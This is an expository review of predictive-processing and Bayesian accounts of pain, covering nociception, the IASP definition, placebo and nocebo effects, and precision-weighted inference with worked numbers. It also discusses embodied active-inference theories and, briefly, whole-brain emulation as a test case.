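# Pain as inference: predictive-processing accounts and what they imply for brain emulation

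## How pain differs from nociception

Predictive-processing accounts of pain are neuroscientific theories on which pain is the brain's estimate of threat to the body, formed by combining its expectations with signals from the nerves. Rival theories give nerve signals a larger role. On these theories, expectation can increase or reduce pain but cannot replace input from the body. Researchers on both sides distinguish pain, which is an experience, from nociception, which is the nervous system's detection and signaling of actual or potential tissue damage. The two usually occur together, but each can occur without the other.

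### Defining pain and nociception

Nociception begins in nociceptors, sensory nerve cells that respond to damaging or nearly damaging heat, pressure or chemicals. Much of it goes unnoticed. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) includes adjustments of posture, such as shifting one's weight after sitting too long in one position, among the automatic responses that nociception triggers below awareness. When a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthesia, the patient's heart rate and blood pressure may rise. *Nociception versus Pain*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, classes this as nociception without pain. Its example of pain without nociception is a patient who has pain after a stroke.

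The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ..." Clinicians and researchers widely use this definition, which the IASP revised in 2020. The accompanying notes add that activity in sensory neurons alone is not enough to infer pain.

A 14-member task force took about two years to settle on the word "resembling" in the revised definition of pain. The previous definition, from 1979, ended with "or described in terms of such damage", and critics objected that infants, animals and people with severe cognitive impairments cannot describe anything. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) recount in *The Revised IASP definition of pain* that the task force first tried "perceived as such damage", then dropped it after the philosopher Murat Aydede warned that it might exclude the same groups. Peter Singer and two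 other philosophers identified a deeper fault in the 1979 definition, which confused what it is to be in pain with how an observer can tell.

The definition also covers pain without injury, as long as it resembles the pain of injury. Neuropathic pain comes from a lesion or disease of the nerves or brain areas that serve bodily sensation. It may appear far from the lesion, such as in the foot when something compresses a nerve root in the back, or in a limb that the person no longer has (phantom pain). In nociplastic pain, which is probably common in fibromyalgia and low back pain, nociception is abnormal without clear evidence of tissue damage or nerve disease. Even when there is damage, it can be a poor guide to pain. Scans of arthritic knees, for example, correspond poorly to patients' reports of pain.

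In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object that the definition requires a link between pain and tissue damage and then permits exceptions. This is a fair description, but it may not invalidate the definition, which identifies a familiar kind of experience by its usual cause and then includes other experiences because they are like it.

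Pain without tissue damage can still involve nerve signals. A damaged nerve can fire with nothing harmful touching the skin, and nociplastic pain by definition involves altered nociception. So the definition of pain allows for pain that the brain generates with no input from the body, but it gives no evidence that such pain exists. Van Strien and Hollmann call nociception an input to the brain and pain an output of it. This description leaves open the disputed question of how much the output depends on the input.

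### The route up and the route down

Suppose someone touches a hot pan. The heat excites the endings of nociceptors in the fingertip, and electrical impulses travel along their thinly insulated (Aδ) and uninsulated (C) fibres to the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter. From there the signal can pass to motor neurons in the cord, triggering a reflex that pulls the hand back and does not need the brain.

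The dorsal horn also processes the signal before passing it on. Its output depends on the balance between excitatory and inhibitory cells in a local network. Inflammation or nerve injury can upset that balance. A painful stimulus may then hurt more than it used to (hyperalgesia), or a harmless one, such as light touch, may hurt (allodynia).

Other neurons carry the signal onward from the dorsal horn. Many cross to the opposite side of the spinal cord and extend up to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that filters sensory input and distributes it to the cortex. Parallel tracts end lower down, in the brainstem. One reaches the parabrachial complex, a cluster of cells that responds to many kinds of danger and connects to the amygdala, which is central to fear and other emotions.

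In the classical scheme, the thalamus sends signals to three cortical areas with separate functions. The somatosensory cortex registers the location and quality of the pain, the posterior insula its intensity, and the cingulate cortex its unpleasantness. Van Strien and Hollmann consider this too simple. Researchers once spoke of a "pain matrix", a fixed network for pain, but no brain region processes only pain, and people often still feel pain after substantial lesions along these pathways. Damage can nonetheless remove one component of pain and leave others intact. Some patients with lesions of the insula recognise a stimulus as painful but do not mind it, a condition neurologists call pain asymbolia.

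Signals also run down from the brain to the spinal cord. One much-studied route runs from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that coordinates defensive behaviour. The periaqueductal gray projects to the rostral ventromedial medulla, in the lowest part of the brainstem, which projects to the dorsal horn of the spinal cord. ON cells in the medulla strengthen nociceptive signalling in the cord, and OFF cells weaken it. Opioid drugs relieve pain partly through this route. It also helps explain why people in mortal danger may feel little pain from a serious wound. The amygdala acts on the periaqueductal gray, so pain does not get in the way of escape.

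The descending route complicates any argument based on expectation. If a patient expects relief and then feels less pain, the frontal cortex may have damped the signal in the spinal cord so that less of it reached the brain, or the same signal may have reached the brain and been interpreted differently. Researchers have to measure more than the pain to distinguish these explanations.

### Placebo effects, nocebo effects and ratings

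Most experiments on expectation and pain use placebos, treatments with no active ingredient. People often improve after taking a sugar pill, but the pill doesn't cause all of the improvement. Symptoms come and go, people tend to seek treatment when they feel worst, and patients and doctors may see the improvement they hope for. Benedetti (2025), in *The concept of placebo/nocebo response and effect*, calls the whole improvement the "placebo response" and reserves "placebo effect" for the part that psychological factors produce. To isolate that part, researchers also need an untreated group, which most clinical trials lack.

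Expectation and conditioning are two of the main psychological factors in pain. Someone who has often taken a painkiller of a certain shape, colour and taste may get relief from an inert pill that looks the same, and this experience strengthens the expectation of relief. The reduction in pain is called placebo hypoalgesia or, in many papers, "placebo analgesia". Expectation also affects how well real drugs work. The review *Placebo and nocebo effects on pain* (Zamfira, Fassina and colleagues, 2026) reports that painkillers work better when patients know they are getting them than when staff give them covertly.

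Nocebo effects are the opposite of placebo effects. The word is Latin for "I shall harm", and W. P. Kennedy introduced it into medicine in 1961. Expecting harm can increase pain (nocebo hyperalgesia) or lead people to report pain from a harmless stimulus, such as touch (nocebo allodynia). The expectation can come from a warning, a bad past experience, or watching someone else suffer.

An episode in New Zealand illustrates the possible scale of such cases and how hard they are to interpret. In 2007 the maker of a thyroid medicine moved production to another country. The active ingredient stayed the same, but the inert ingredients changed, and with them the tablet's colour, size, markings and taste. Colloca (2023), in *The Nocebo Effect*, reports that side-effect reports rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months. By Benedetti's standard this is at most a nocebo response, because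 there was no comparison group and reports may have risen more than symptoms did.

Researchers measure pain mainly by asking people to rate it. Participants choose a number from 0 to 10, or mark a point on a line that is usually 100 millimetres long. The lower end means no pain, but the wording at the upper end varies from scale to scale. *Pain as bad as you can imagine or extremely severe pain?* compared two wordings in a trial. On one common questionnaire, a 10 means the worst pain the respondent can imagine. People differ in what they can imagine, so one person's 6 need not equal another's. Comparing ratings from the same person avoids that difficulty, but an expectation could still change how the person judges the feeling without changing the feeling itself.

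Brain scans do not yet remove the need for people to report their own pain. Patterns of brain activity can help predict how much pain people report, but Raja and colleagues note that another IASP task force concluded that imaging cannot replace those reports.

### The vocabulary of predictive processing

Predictive processing is a general theory of perception, and its terms are easiest to learn from vision. The retina converts light into a pattern of nerve firing, and the brain has to infer what in the world caused that pattern. Hermann von Helmholtz was already writing about "unconscious inference" in the 1860s.

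A woman comes home at dusk and sees a dark shape on the armchair where her black cat usually sleeps. Her *prior* is how probable she considers each possibility before taking the current signal into account. Here, a cat is probable and a black jumper less so. The *likelihood* is how probable this blur would be if the cat were there, and how probable if it were the jumper. The two look much alike in poor light, so the likelihood barely favours either. Combining the prior and the likelihood gives the *posterior*, her resulting estimate, and she sees a cat.

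How much each ingredient counts depends on its *precision*. In statistics precision is the inverse of variance, so a signal that varies little from one moment to the next is precise and carries a lot of weight. At dusk the visual signal is imprecise and the prior wins. When she switches on the lamp, the signal becomes precise enough to overrule what she expected. (Precision is not the same as feeling sure. Zamfira and colleagues keep the word "confidence" for the conscious feeling, and its role in pain is still a matter of debate.)

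Her brain can do this only if it has some model of how cats and jumpers look from the doorway. In this theory, the brain's internal model of what causes its sensory signals is called the *generative model*, and the brain uses it to predict those signals. If there is a cat on the chair, her eyes should receive signals that match ears and fur. With the lamp on, they receive signals that match knitted wool. The difference between the predicted and received signals is the *prediction error*, and here it is large enough to change the brain's estimate, so she now sees a jumper.

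On the predictive-processing view, called the inferential view from here on, the brain infers the state of the body, using the nociceptive signal as evidence. Earlier injuries, a doctor's words or the sight of a needle shape the prior. The person feels the posterior, which combines the prior with the evidence. On this view, a placebo reduces pain by supplying a prior of relief, and a nocebo increases it by supplying a prior of harm. The size of either effect should depend on the precision of the prior and of the signal, which experimenters can test.

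The armchair example is limited, though, because there was always a shape on the chair. With her eyes shut, the woman would not have seen a cat, however firmly she expected one. But people do see things in dreams and hallucinations that nothing in front of them explains. We can't tell from the vocabulary alone whether pain can arise in a similar way, from the brain's model with no signal to interpret.

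### Whole-brain emulation

We can ask that question unusually clearly about a whole-brain emulation, which is software that copies the functional structure of a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea as scanning a brain in detail and building a software model from the scan. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) stresses that an emulation has to match the brain's internal causal dynamics as well as its outputs. No one has come close to doing this for a human being. In 2025, the largest piece of human brain that researchers had imaged finely enough to show single synapses was about one cubic millimetre.

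An operator could set an emulation's nociceptive input to zero, whereas in a living patient it is hard to be certain that no nociceptive signal remains. If pain depends on signals from the body, removing the input should remove the pain. If pain is an estimate, the outcome depends on whether the brain infers from the missing signal that the body is safe or that the brain has lost contact with it.

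## Pain as the brain's estimate of threat to the body

Before neuroscientists described pain in terms of Bayes's rule, the psychologist Ronald Melzack had concluded that the brain can produce pain without input from the body part that hurts. His "neuromatrix" theory is the main precursor of the inferential view, which keeps his emphasis on the brain and adds a rule for how expectations and signals combine.

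### Melzack's neuromatrix

In 1965 Melzack and the physiologist Patrick Wall proposed that the dorsal horn of the spinal cord works like a gate. Activity in large nerve fibres, which carry touch, tends to close the gate to signals from the small fibres that carry nociception. Signals descending from the brain can also open or close it. In *From the gate to the neuromatrix*, Melzack (1999) wrote that after this theory nobody could explain pain only by events outside the brain and spinal cord.

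But a gate in the spinal cord can only adjust signals that reach it, so the gate theory does not account for why some people with a completely severed spinal cord still feel pain in parts of the body below the break. Melzack (2001), in *Pain and the Neuromatrix in the Brain*, drew four conclusions from such patients and from amputees with phantom limbs. First, a phantom feels so real that the same brain processes probably underlie our experience of the ordinary body, and these processes can evidently run without input. Second, phantoms can have all the qualities of a normal limb, including pain, so the neural patterns behind those qualities must originate in the brain, although stimuli may trigger them. Third, the brain also produces our feeling that the body is a single thing and belongs to us. Fourth, genes build much of this machinery, although experience modifies it. An article in The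 Psychologist cites people born without a limb who nevertheless feel a phantom, and occasionally pain.

Melzack's neuromatrix is a large network of loops that connect the thalamus with the cortex and the cortex with the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion. As nerve impulses circulate through these loops, the network gives them a characteristic pattern called the "neurosignature". The pattern goes to brain areas that turn it into awareness and to circuits that produce movement. Signals from the skin and organs influence the pattern, as do sight, thoughts, emotions, inhibition within the brain and the body's stress systems.

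This lists influences on pain without a rule for combining them, so it doesn't specify how much a doctor's reassurance should reduce the pain of a burn, or when reassurance should stop working. Melzack's argument from phantom limbs is also open to challenge, because losing a limb does not necessarily end the signals. He had himself suggested in 1978, with John Loeser, that cells in the spinal cord and brain may fire abnormally after losing their normal input.

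### Bayes's rule for pain

The rule that Melzack's theory lacked comes from probability theory. Hechler, Endres and Thorwart (2016), in *Why Harmless Sensations Might Hurt in Individuals with Chronic Pain*, write it for pain as follows:

$$p(\text{pain}\mid\text{sensation}) = \frac{p(\text{sensation}\mid\text{pain})\; p(\text{pain})}{p(\text{sensation})}$$

On the right, p(pain) is the prior and p(sensation | pain) is the likelihood. Dividing by p(sensation), the overall probability of the sensation, accounts for its other possible causes. The left side is the posterior.

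Hechler and colleagues illustrate the rule with Sarah, a 13-year-old who has had abdominal pain for over a year, since a severe inflammation. On the morning of an exam, she runs for the bus and notices mild stitches and breathlessness. They give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose such sensations occur 80% of the time when something is wrong in her abdomen and 40% of the time when nothing is. If Sarah's prior for something being wrong is 50%, the sensations raise it to 67%. A classmate with a prior of 5% and the same sensations ends up at about 10%. Sarah's posterior also becomes her next prior, so a second bout of the same sensations would raise it to 80%.

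The formula is awkward, though, because pain is an experience, and it seems odd for the brain to infer an experience from evidence and thereby have it. Ongaro and Kaptchuk (2019), in *Symptom perception, placebo effects, and the Bayesian brain*, accept this: "we feel pain because we predict that we are in pain". Tabor, Thacker and colleagues (2017), in *Pain*, avoid the problem by saying that the brain estimates threat to the body. Pain is then what it is like for the brain to settle on a high estimate. Their account also gives pain a purpose, since pain arises when the organism's immediate objective is to protect its body. This fits the case of people wounded in mortal danger, who may feel little pain while their immediate objective is to escape.

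Ongaro and Kaptchuk propose that the brain normally works with the hypothesis that the body is healthy. A healthy body produces many small aches and changes in heartbeat, and as long as these stay within the expected range, the brain treats them as noise and the person feels no symptom. When the signals fall outside that range, the brain has to find a hypothesis that fits them better. If the best one is that something is wrong with the body, the person feels a symptom such as pain.

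### Why confidence matters

Sarah's case has only two possibilities, but pain comes in degrees. Büchel, Geuter and colleagues (2014), in *Placebo Analgesia*, therefore treat both the expectation and the incoming signal as bell curves (normal, or Gaussian, distributions) on a pain scale. The centre of each curve is the expected or sensed level of pain. The width, measured by the standard deviation (SD), represents uncertainty. For two such curves, Bayes's rule reduces to a weighted average:

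$$\text{felt pain} = \frac{\pi_e E + \pi_s S}{\pi_e + \pi_s}, \qquad \pi = \frac{1}{\text{SD}^2}$$

Here *E* is the expected pain, *S* the sensed pain, and each π is a precision. Suppose a hot probe produces a signal of 60 out of 100, with an SD of 10. A volunteer has rubbed a cream on her arm and confidently expects a pain of 30, also with an SD of 10. Both precisions are 1/100, so the two values count equally and she feels 45. If she doubts the cream, she might still expect 30 but with an SD of 20. The expectation's precision is then 1/400, a quarter of the signal's, so it gets a fifth of the total weight and she feels 54. If she instead confidently expects 90, perhaps because she was warned, she feels 75.

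| Expected pain | Sensed pain | Weight of expectation | Felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular expectation | 60 (SD 10) | 0% | 60 |
| 30 (SD 10) | 60 (SD 10) | 50% | 45 |
| 30 (SD 20) | 60 (SD 10) | 20% | 54 |
| 90 (SD 10) | 60 (SD 10) | 50% | 75 |
| 30 (SD 10) | 60 (SD 20) | 80% | 36 |

In the last row, the cream is as convincing as in the second, but the signal is less precise, and the placebo effect grows from 15 points to 24. Büchel and colleagues therefore expect larger placebo effects for variable pain, such as irritable bowel pain, than for a well-controlled laboratory stimulus. Ongaro and Kaptchuk use the same reasoning to explain why acute pain usually matches an injury more closely than chronic pain does. A sudden, unfamiliar injury produces a clear signal, and the person has no strong expectations about it. In many chronic conditions, the signals are ambiguous and the patient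 has had years to form expectations.

Combining expectations with sensory signals makes the brain's estimates more accurate if the expectations are usually well founded. In the second row of the table, the combined estimate has an SD of about 7, lower than that of either the expectation or the signal. A placebo causes an error by supplying a false expectation. Anchisi and Zanon (2015), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Sensory and Cognitive Integration in Pain Perception*, offer the general gain in accuracy as a possible explanation for why placebo effects exist. Tabor and colleagues compare these effects to visual illusions, which are also errors made by a process that generally works well.

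Büchel and colleagues cite a study by Pollo and others as support for the role of precision. Patients who heard that an infusion contained a powerful painkiller showed a larger placebo effect than patients who heard that it was either a painkiller or a placebo. The second message makes the expectation less optimistic as well as less precise. Someone who thinks that a pain of 30 and a pain of 60 are equally likely expects 45 on average, and that alone would shrink the effect. Büchel and colleagues acknowledge that they could have modelled the message with a second expectation at 60, and call for experiments that vary the expected level and its precision separately.

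Büchel and colleagues' other main example is an experiment by Colloca and Benedetti. During training, the experimenters secretly reduced the stimulus whenever a cue for "treatment" appeared. Pain ratings were about 1 with the cue and about 6 without it. In the test, the stimulus was equally strong in both conditions, yet the ratings differed by 3.5 points. Büchel and colleagues also give the rating with the cue as about 3.5, but a 3.5-point drop from 6 would make it 2.5. Both figures lie between the expected 1 and the sensed 6, as the rule requires. However, nobody measured the precisions that set the weights, so any rating between 1 and 6 would have fitted.

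A later study by the same group compared four training trials with one. The stimulus was reduced by the same amount in both cases, but four trials produced a stronger and longer-lasting placebo effect. Repetition could have done this by making the expectation more precise or through ordinary learning, in which an association gets stronger with each pairing. The result therefore does little to support Bayes's rule over ordinary learning.

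### Cues, causes and time

So far this section has described the brain combining one expectation with one signal. Tabor and colleagues describe three problems the brain has to solve in practice: combining several cues, deciding which of them share a cause, and keeping its estimate up to date.

Their example of *cue combination* is an experiment by Moseley and Arntz, who applied a painfully cold object to volunteers' skin while showing them a red or a blue light. The same stimulus felt hotter and more painful with the red light. For some volunteers, the pain was twice as intense. People associate red with heat and danger, so on this account the light counted as evidence of threat alongside the nociceptive signal. The calculation is the same weighted average as before, with the light in place of the expectation. (In the equation that Tabor and colleagues print, each cue has the other's weight.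 Their text and figures make clear that the more precise cue should count for more.)

The weighted average must be incomplete, because it lets an expectation change the felt pain more the further it lies from the signal. A volunteer who confidently expected no pain but sensed 60 would feel 30 under this rule. More likely, she would decide that the cream was useless. With the SDs of 10 used above, the gap between expectation and signal should have an SD of about 14, so a gap of 30 is unusual but possible. A gap of 60 is more than four SDs, which strongly suggests that the expectation and the signal are not about the same thing.

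*Causal inference* is the problem of deciding whether a cue and a signal have the same cause. If the brain decides they do, it combines them, and otherwise it keeps them apart. Tabor and colleagues propose a test in which volunteers first learn to associate colours with temperatures. The experimenter then breaks the association by showing red with a probe at 41°C and blue with one at 49°C. If the mismatch is large enough, colour should stop affecting pain. Büchel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about placebos. When the pain is far worse than the patient expected, the brain may drop the hypothesis "this treatment works" and adopt "they have tricked me", which explains the signal much better.

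The same idea can explain why painkillers work less well when staff give them covertly. Ongaro and Kaptchuk suggest that when the drug weakens the signal, a patient who knows about the drug can attribute the change to it. Without that explanation, the brain may treat the change as noise and keep its hypothesis that the pain is continuing.

To illustrate *integration over time*, Tabor and colleagues consider a broken wrist in a cast. As the bone heals, the threat declines, and signals from the wrist should lower the brain's estimate. But the cast limits what the patient can see, touch and move, so the evidence is poor. Suppose the estimate starts at 60 (SD 10) and three readings of 20 follow. If the readings are as precise as the starting estimate, the estimate falls to 30. If the cast makes their SD three times as large, it falls only to 50, and the wrist hurts for longer than the injury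 warrants. A frightening accident could slow the fall further by making the original estimate highly precise. Tabor and colleagues suggest that something like this may contribute to complex regional pain syndrome, in which severe pain persists in a limb after an injury, but they present the example as abstract.

Phantom limb pain is the extreme case, because the patient can no longer test the limb at all. In the formula, a missing reading has a precision of zero and so has no weight. The estimate therefore stays where it was unless it fades by itself, whereas precise readings of zero would lower it. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* similarly describes phantom limbs as predictions that persist because no errors arrive to correct them. Abnormal firing in injured nerves is a competing explanation.

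Tabor and colleagues propose testing integration over time by giving a volunteer pulses of heat at 42°C on the left arm and 48°C on the right, then switching both arms to 45°C. If the brain averages over time, the right arm should hurt more. The opposite result is also plausible, since 45°C might come as a relief after 48°C. Büchel and colleagues cite a study by Leknes and others in which a moderately painful stimulus felt pleasant when the alternative was worse. A simple averaging model would need an addition to explain such a contrast effect. There is better evidence that people keep track of pain in order to forecast it. *Computational and neural mechanisms of statistical pain learning* reports that volunteers' predictions of the next painful stimulus fitted a model of Bayesian updating, although forecasting pain is different from feeling it.

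### Predictions down, errors up

The usual proposal for how nerve cells could do these calculations is *predictive coding*. Higher levels of the nervous system send predictions to lower levels, which send back only the part of the signal that the predictions missed.

Take the volunteer who expects 30 and receives a signal of 60. In simplified form, the process goes like this:

1. Before the heat arrives, areas at the front of the brain send a prediction of 30 along the descending route to the dorsal horn.
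2. The heat produces a signal of 60. Cells at the lower level compare it with the prediction and find an error of 30.
3. The error travels up. Its precision determines how strongly it affects the next level, much as a volume control determines how loud a sound is. Engineers call this amplification the *gain*.
4. The higher level raises its estimate and sends down a new prediction, which leaves a smaller error. The cycle repeats until the estimate settles.

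*Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* sets out the simplest formula for the last step, in which the estimate changes in proportion to the error. Taken literally, this would move the volunteer's estimate all the way to 60, where the error disappears. The estimate stops at 45 because moving away from the expectation also creates an error. At 45, the estimate is 15 points from both the signal and the expectation, which are equally precise, so the two errors cancel. With the vague expectation, the errors cancel at 54, which is 6 points from the signal and 24 from the expectation, because the signal is four times as precise as the expectation.

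The precision-weighted average can also be computed in one step. Chen (2023), in *Hierarchical predictive coding in distributed pain circuits*, shows that it equals the starting value plus the gain times the error, provided that the gain is the new information's share of the total precision. The result is 30 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 for the confident volunteer and 30 + 0.8 × 30 = 54 for the doubtful one.

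Expectations come partly from higher levels of the hierarchy, because each level's posterior serves as the prior for the level below. Suppose a patient believes that her doctor is competent. This makes it probable that the cream works, so the heat should be mild and the dorsal horn should receive only a weak signal. Büchel and colleagues imagine that the patient then reads in a newspaper that the doctor is involved in a malpractice suit. Her expectations may change at every level, although nothing has happened to her skin. Priors also carry over from one occasion to the next, so what she concludes about a treatment becomes her expectation the next time she receives it.

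The scheme also suggests that patients would feel more pain if predictions failed to reach the lower levels, which would then have nothing to compare the signal with and would send more of it up as error. Büchel and colleagues cite two findings that fit. Placebo effects disappear when researchers disrupt the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses, and patients with Alzheimer's disease, which impairs this area, can lose them as well. But these findings also fit the bottom-up view, because if the prefrontal cortex simply switches on the descending pathway that damps nociception, disrupting it should abolish placebo effects.

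### One pain system instead of two

Büchel and colleagues propose treating the ascending and descending pathways as a single *recurrent* system, in which signals circulate between levels in both directions. Predictive coding needs such a system because every level has to receive predictions and return errors.

This argument draws on anatomy. The route that descends from the cingulate cortex to the periaqueductal gray and the medulla also has ascending connections. The periaqueductal gray is central to descending control, but it also responds strongly to painful stimuli and relays nociceptive information upward. Similarly, parts of the insula and cingulate cortex that respond to pain also help to regulate it. Opioids, the brain's main chemical regulators of pain, act in nearly all regions of both the ascending and descending pathways, with the notable exception of the primary somatosensory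 cortex. It is therefore hard to separate the regions involved in feeling pain from those involved in controlling it.

Early imaging studies of placebo effects found changes mainly in the brain, and some researchers thought that most of the effect arose there. Later studies also found changes in the medulla and even the spinal cord, which supports Büchel and colleagues' conclusion that expectation acts throughout the hierarchy rather than at a single gate. Some of the relevant connections are rather sparse, such as those from the dorsal horn to the medulla, though signals could take other routes. A bigger problem is that two-way connections are common in the nervous system and can serve many purposes. A thermostat, for example, has a feedback loop but doesn't use Bayes's rule. The anatomy therefore shows that predictive coding is possible in the pain system, but not that it happens.

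The standard explanation of placebo pain relief is that expecting relief causes the brain to release its own opioids, which weaken the nociceptive signal. The opioid-blocking drug naloxone reduces many placebo effects, which supports this explanation. Büchel and colleagues accept that opioids relieve pain directly, but make the bolder proposal that opioids also signal the precision of predictions.

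The argument comes from research on fear learning, in which a neutral cue, such as a tone, precedes a painful shock. Once the cue predicts the shock, it triggers a release of opioids. Naloxone, which blocks opioids, strengthens this learning and also interferes with unlearning, when the cue appears without the shock. Researchers originally explained the stronger learning by proposing that opioids dull the shock, so blocking them makes it more surprising. That can't explain the effect on unlearning, when there is no shock to dull, so opioids most likely affect the prediction. These findings don't establish that opioids encode the prediction's precision, rather than its size or its influence on learning.

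The precision hypothesis could explain why naloxone, even at high doses, often weakens a placebo effect without abolishing it. Blocking opioids should remove the expectation if they carry it, but only reduce its weight if they carry its precision, as happened when the volunteer's SD rose from 10 to 20 and her pain from 45 to 54. In some studies, however, naloxone has no effect on placebo responses. Büchel and colleagues suggest that dopamine, cannabinoids or oxytocin may signal precision in those cases, and that the system used may vary between people. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. They also propose that the prediction and its precision are carried by different chemical signals acting on OFF cells in the medulla, an idea they call "obviously speculative".

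### Three claims that need different evidence

Proponents of the inferential view often conflate three claims: that expectations influence pain, that this influence follows Bayes's rule, and that the brain implements the rule by predictive coding. Someone can accept the first claim without the other two, or the first two without the third.

Few dispute that expectations influence the pain people report. Supporters of the bottom-up view explain this influence by the descending pathway. The influence need not follow Bayes's rule. Expecting relief might simply take 10 points off any pain, however sure the person is. The confident and the doubtful volunteer would then both feel 50, whereas Bayes's rule gives 45 for the confident one and 54 for the doubtful one. An ordinary placebo experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it only compares one treatment with none.

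To show that pain follows Bayes's rule, researchers have to vary precision and check that the weights shift accordingly. The experiments discussed later attempt this. A good fit would show that people's pain behaves as if the brain were combining information in this way. Tabor and colleagues distinguish this kind of account, which describes what an ideal estimator would do, from an account of the physiology. The first kind leaves open which physiological processes produce the pain.

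Predictive coding is one way to perform Bayesian inference. *With or without you*, a review of both theories, describes it as a way of representing and processing information that can serve other goals too. A system might send only errors to save capacity, much as video compression stores only what changes from one frame to the next. Bayesian inference also does not require predictive coding. Groups of neurons could, for example, represent the whole bell curves and combine them directly, without calculating an error. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* uses the language of predictive coding but notes that other schemes would also work. *Predictive coding I* (2024) warns against equating predictive coding with the broader ideas that prior beliefs shape experience or that the brain has a generative model of the world, which many neuroscientists accept.

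Evidence for predictive coding has to come from inside the nervous system, as separate signals for predictions and errors. These are hard to tell apart in a brain scan, which adds them together. Büchel and colleagues devised an experiment that makes use of this summing. Volunteers would receive painful or harmless heat, with different expectations of pain. In a region that responds specifically to pain, painful heat that people expect should produce a strong prediction and a small error, while unexpected painful heat should produce a weak prediction and a large error, so the total would stay about the same. Harmless heat should produce no such error, so the response should rise with the expectation of pain.

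Chen's review cites imaging studies that found some of the signals predictive coding would require. In one, the anterior insula's response to painful stimuli matched the prediction errors from a predictive-coding model. In others, part of the posterior insula tracked the intensity of the stimulus. But when researchers compared pain with unpleasant sounds, the anterior insula responded to unexpected intensity in both, which suggests that it signals prediction errors for unpleasant events in general. The posterior insula's error signal was specific to the type of stimulus, so it is a better candidate for a step in the calculation of pain.

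## Pain as part of regulating the whole body

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Thacker (2022) argue in *An Embodied Predictive Processing Theory of Pain Experience* that the nervous, endocrine (hormonal) and immune systems minimise prediction error together, and that pain is a state of all three. They reject the division of labour in the accounts described so far, in which the brain and spinal cord do the estimating and the rest of the body supplies evidence. Their theory builds on the idea, shared by many brain-centred theories, that an organism can reduce prediction error by acting as well as by changing its estimate.

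### Reducing error by acting

If the brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C and the body cools to 36°C, the brain could remove the error by lowering its estimate. The new estimate would be accurate, but the body would stay cold. Shivering removes the error by warming the body until it matches the prediction. Theorists call this second strategy *active inference*.

Movement works the same way in this theory. Tabor and Burr, in *Bayesian learning models of pain*, give the example of reaching for a cup. The brain predicts the sensations of holding the cup before they occur, and reflexes move the arm until they do. The brain must maintain this prediction while the hand is still empty, because if it revised the prediction to match the empty hand, the arm would not move.

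"Prediction" therefore has a second meaning. The volunteer who expected a cream to work made a forecast, which the heat could correct. A prediction that body temperature is 37°C is closer to a goal. Kiverstein and colleagues propose that the body predicts, in this goal-like sense, that it is intact. A burn violates that prediction, and pulling the hand away helps the body become intact again. Guarding a sprained ankle does the same over days. Kiverstein and colleagues also count inflammation and the release of stress hormones as actions, although both are involuntary.

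The neuroscientist Anil Seth applied this reasoning to *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal condition. According to his theory of *interoceptive inference*, emotional feelings come from the brain's predictions about the causes of signals from inside the body. When blood sugar falls, the brain can revise its estimate, and the person feels hungry. The brain can also draw on stored fat through the autonomic nerves, which regulate the organs, or the person can eat. The brain makes some adjustments before any error occurs, such as raising blood pressure ahead of physical effort.

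Pain fits easily into this scheme, but active inference alone gives no reason to think that pain extends beyond the brain, because a brain that monitors and controls a body could do everything described so far.

### Beyond the brain

Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that a nociceptor's steady background activity is a prediction that the surrounding tissue is intact, and that the cell signals an error when heat disturbs this activity. After an injury, nociceptors fire more easily, which on this view is a revised prediction. Chronic pain may arise partly because their sensitivity fails to return to normal.

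The philosopher Rosa Cao has argued that predictive and traditional descriptions of neural signals are equivalent and fit the same evidence. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that her argument relies on separating the cells that predict from the cells that register errors, while their account assigns both functions to one cell. Even so, it is hard to think of an observation that would differ if the nociceptor were only a detector.

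Kiverstein and colleagues include other systems in their account of pain because these systems constantly influence one another. They treat them as a single system that keeps the body intact. An injury triggers inflammation, narrows blood vessels and promotes clotting. The autonomic nervous system prepares the body to fight, flee or freeze, while hormones release energy and later help the body to recover. When a child reaches for a candle flame, heart rate and blood flow start to change before the fingers touch it.

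They describe the boundary of such a system using a concept from statistics, the *Markov blanket*, which is the set of variables that separates the system from everything else. Once we know the values of those variables, we can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside. A cell's blanket corresponds roughly to its membrane. Cells form larger systems with their own blankets, and so on up to the whole person.

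On this view, the edge of the brain and the skin are only two boundaries among many, and Kiverstein and colleagues allow that groups of people may have Markov blankets too. The mathematics therefore can't determine which boundary encloses the pain. Jelle Bruineberg and others also object that a blanket is part of a model, and that treating it as a physical boundary confuses the model with the system it describes. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the boundary is real in systems that minimise prediction error to stay alive, but they assume that organisms are such systems.

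### A pain in the shoulder and a smaller world

Someone with a bad shoulder feels pain there, but she may also find that carrying the shopping has become daunting, seeing friends is an effort and her plans no longer seem to matter. The psychiatrist Eugène Minkowski called pain "an attitude towards the environment". Kiverstein and colleagues think a theory of pain has to explain both the local sensation and this wider change.

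The explanation adapts a proposal by the philosopher Andy Clark. Some predictions are directed inward and keep the body's condition within safe limits, while others are directed outward and guide what the person does. The state of the body affects which features of the world matter, so someone who develops a bad knee starts to see a flight of stairs as a threat rather than a way up. This plausibly explains how one process could produce both the ache and the altered outlook, but Clark's original version, which keeps the predictions in the brain, seems to explain both equally well.

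Other people can also affect pain. Kiverstein and colleagues cite a study by Krahé and others in which people who tend to avoid closeness felt more pain when their partner was present, while securely attached people felt less. One explanation is that supportive company is evidence of safety, which lowers the precision of signals that suggest danger.

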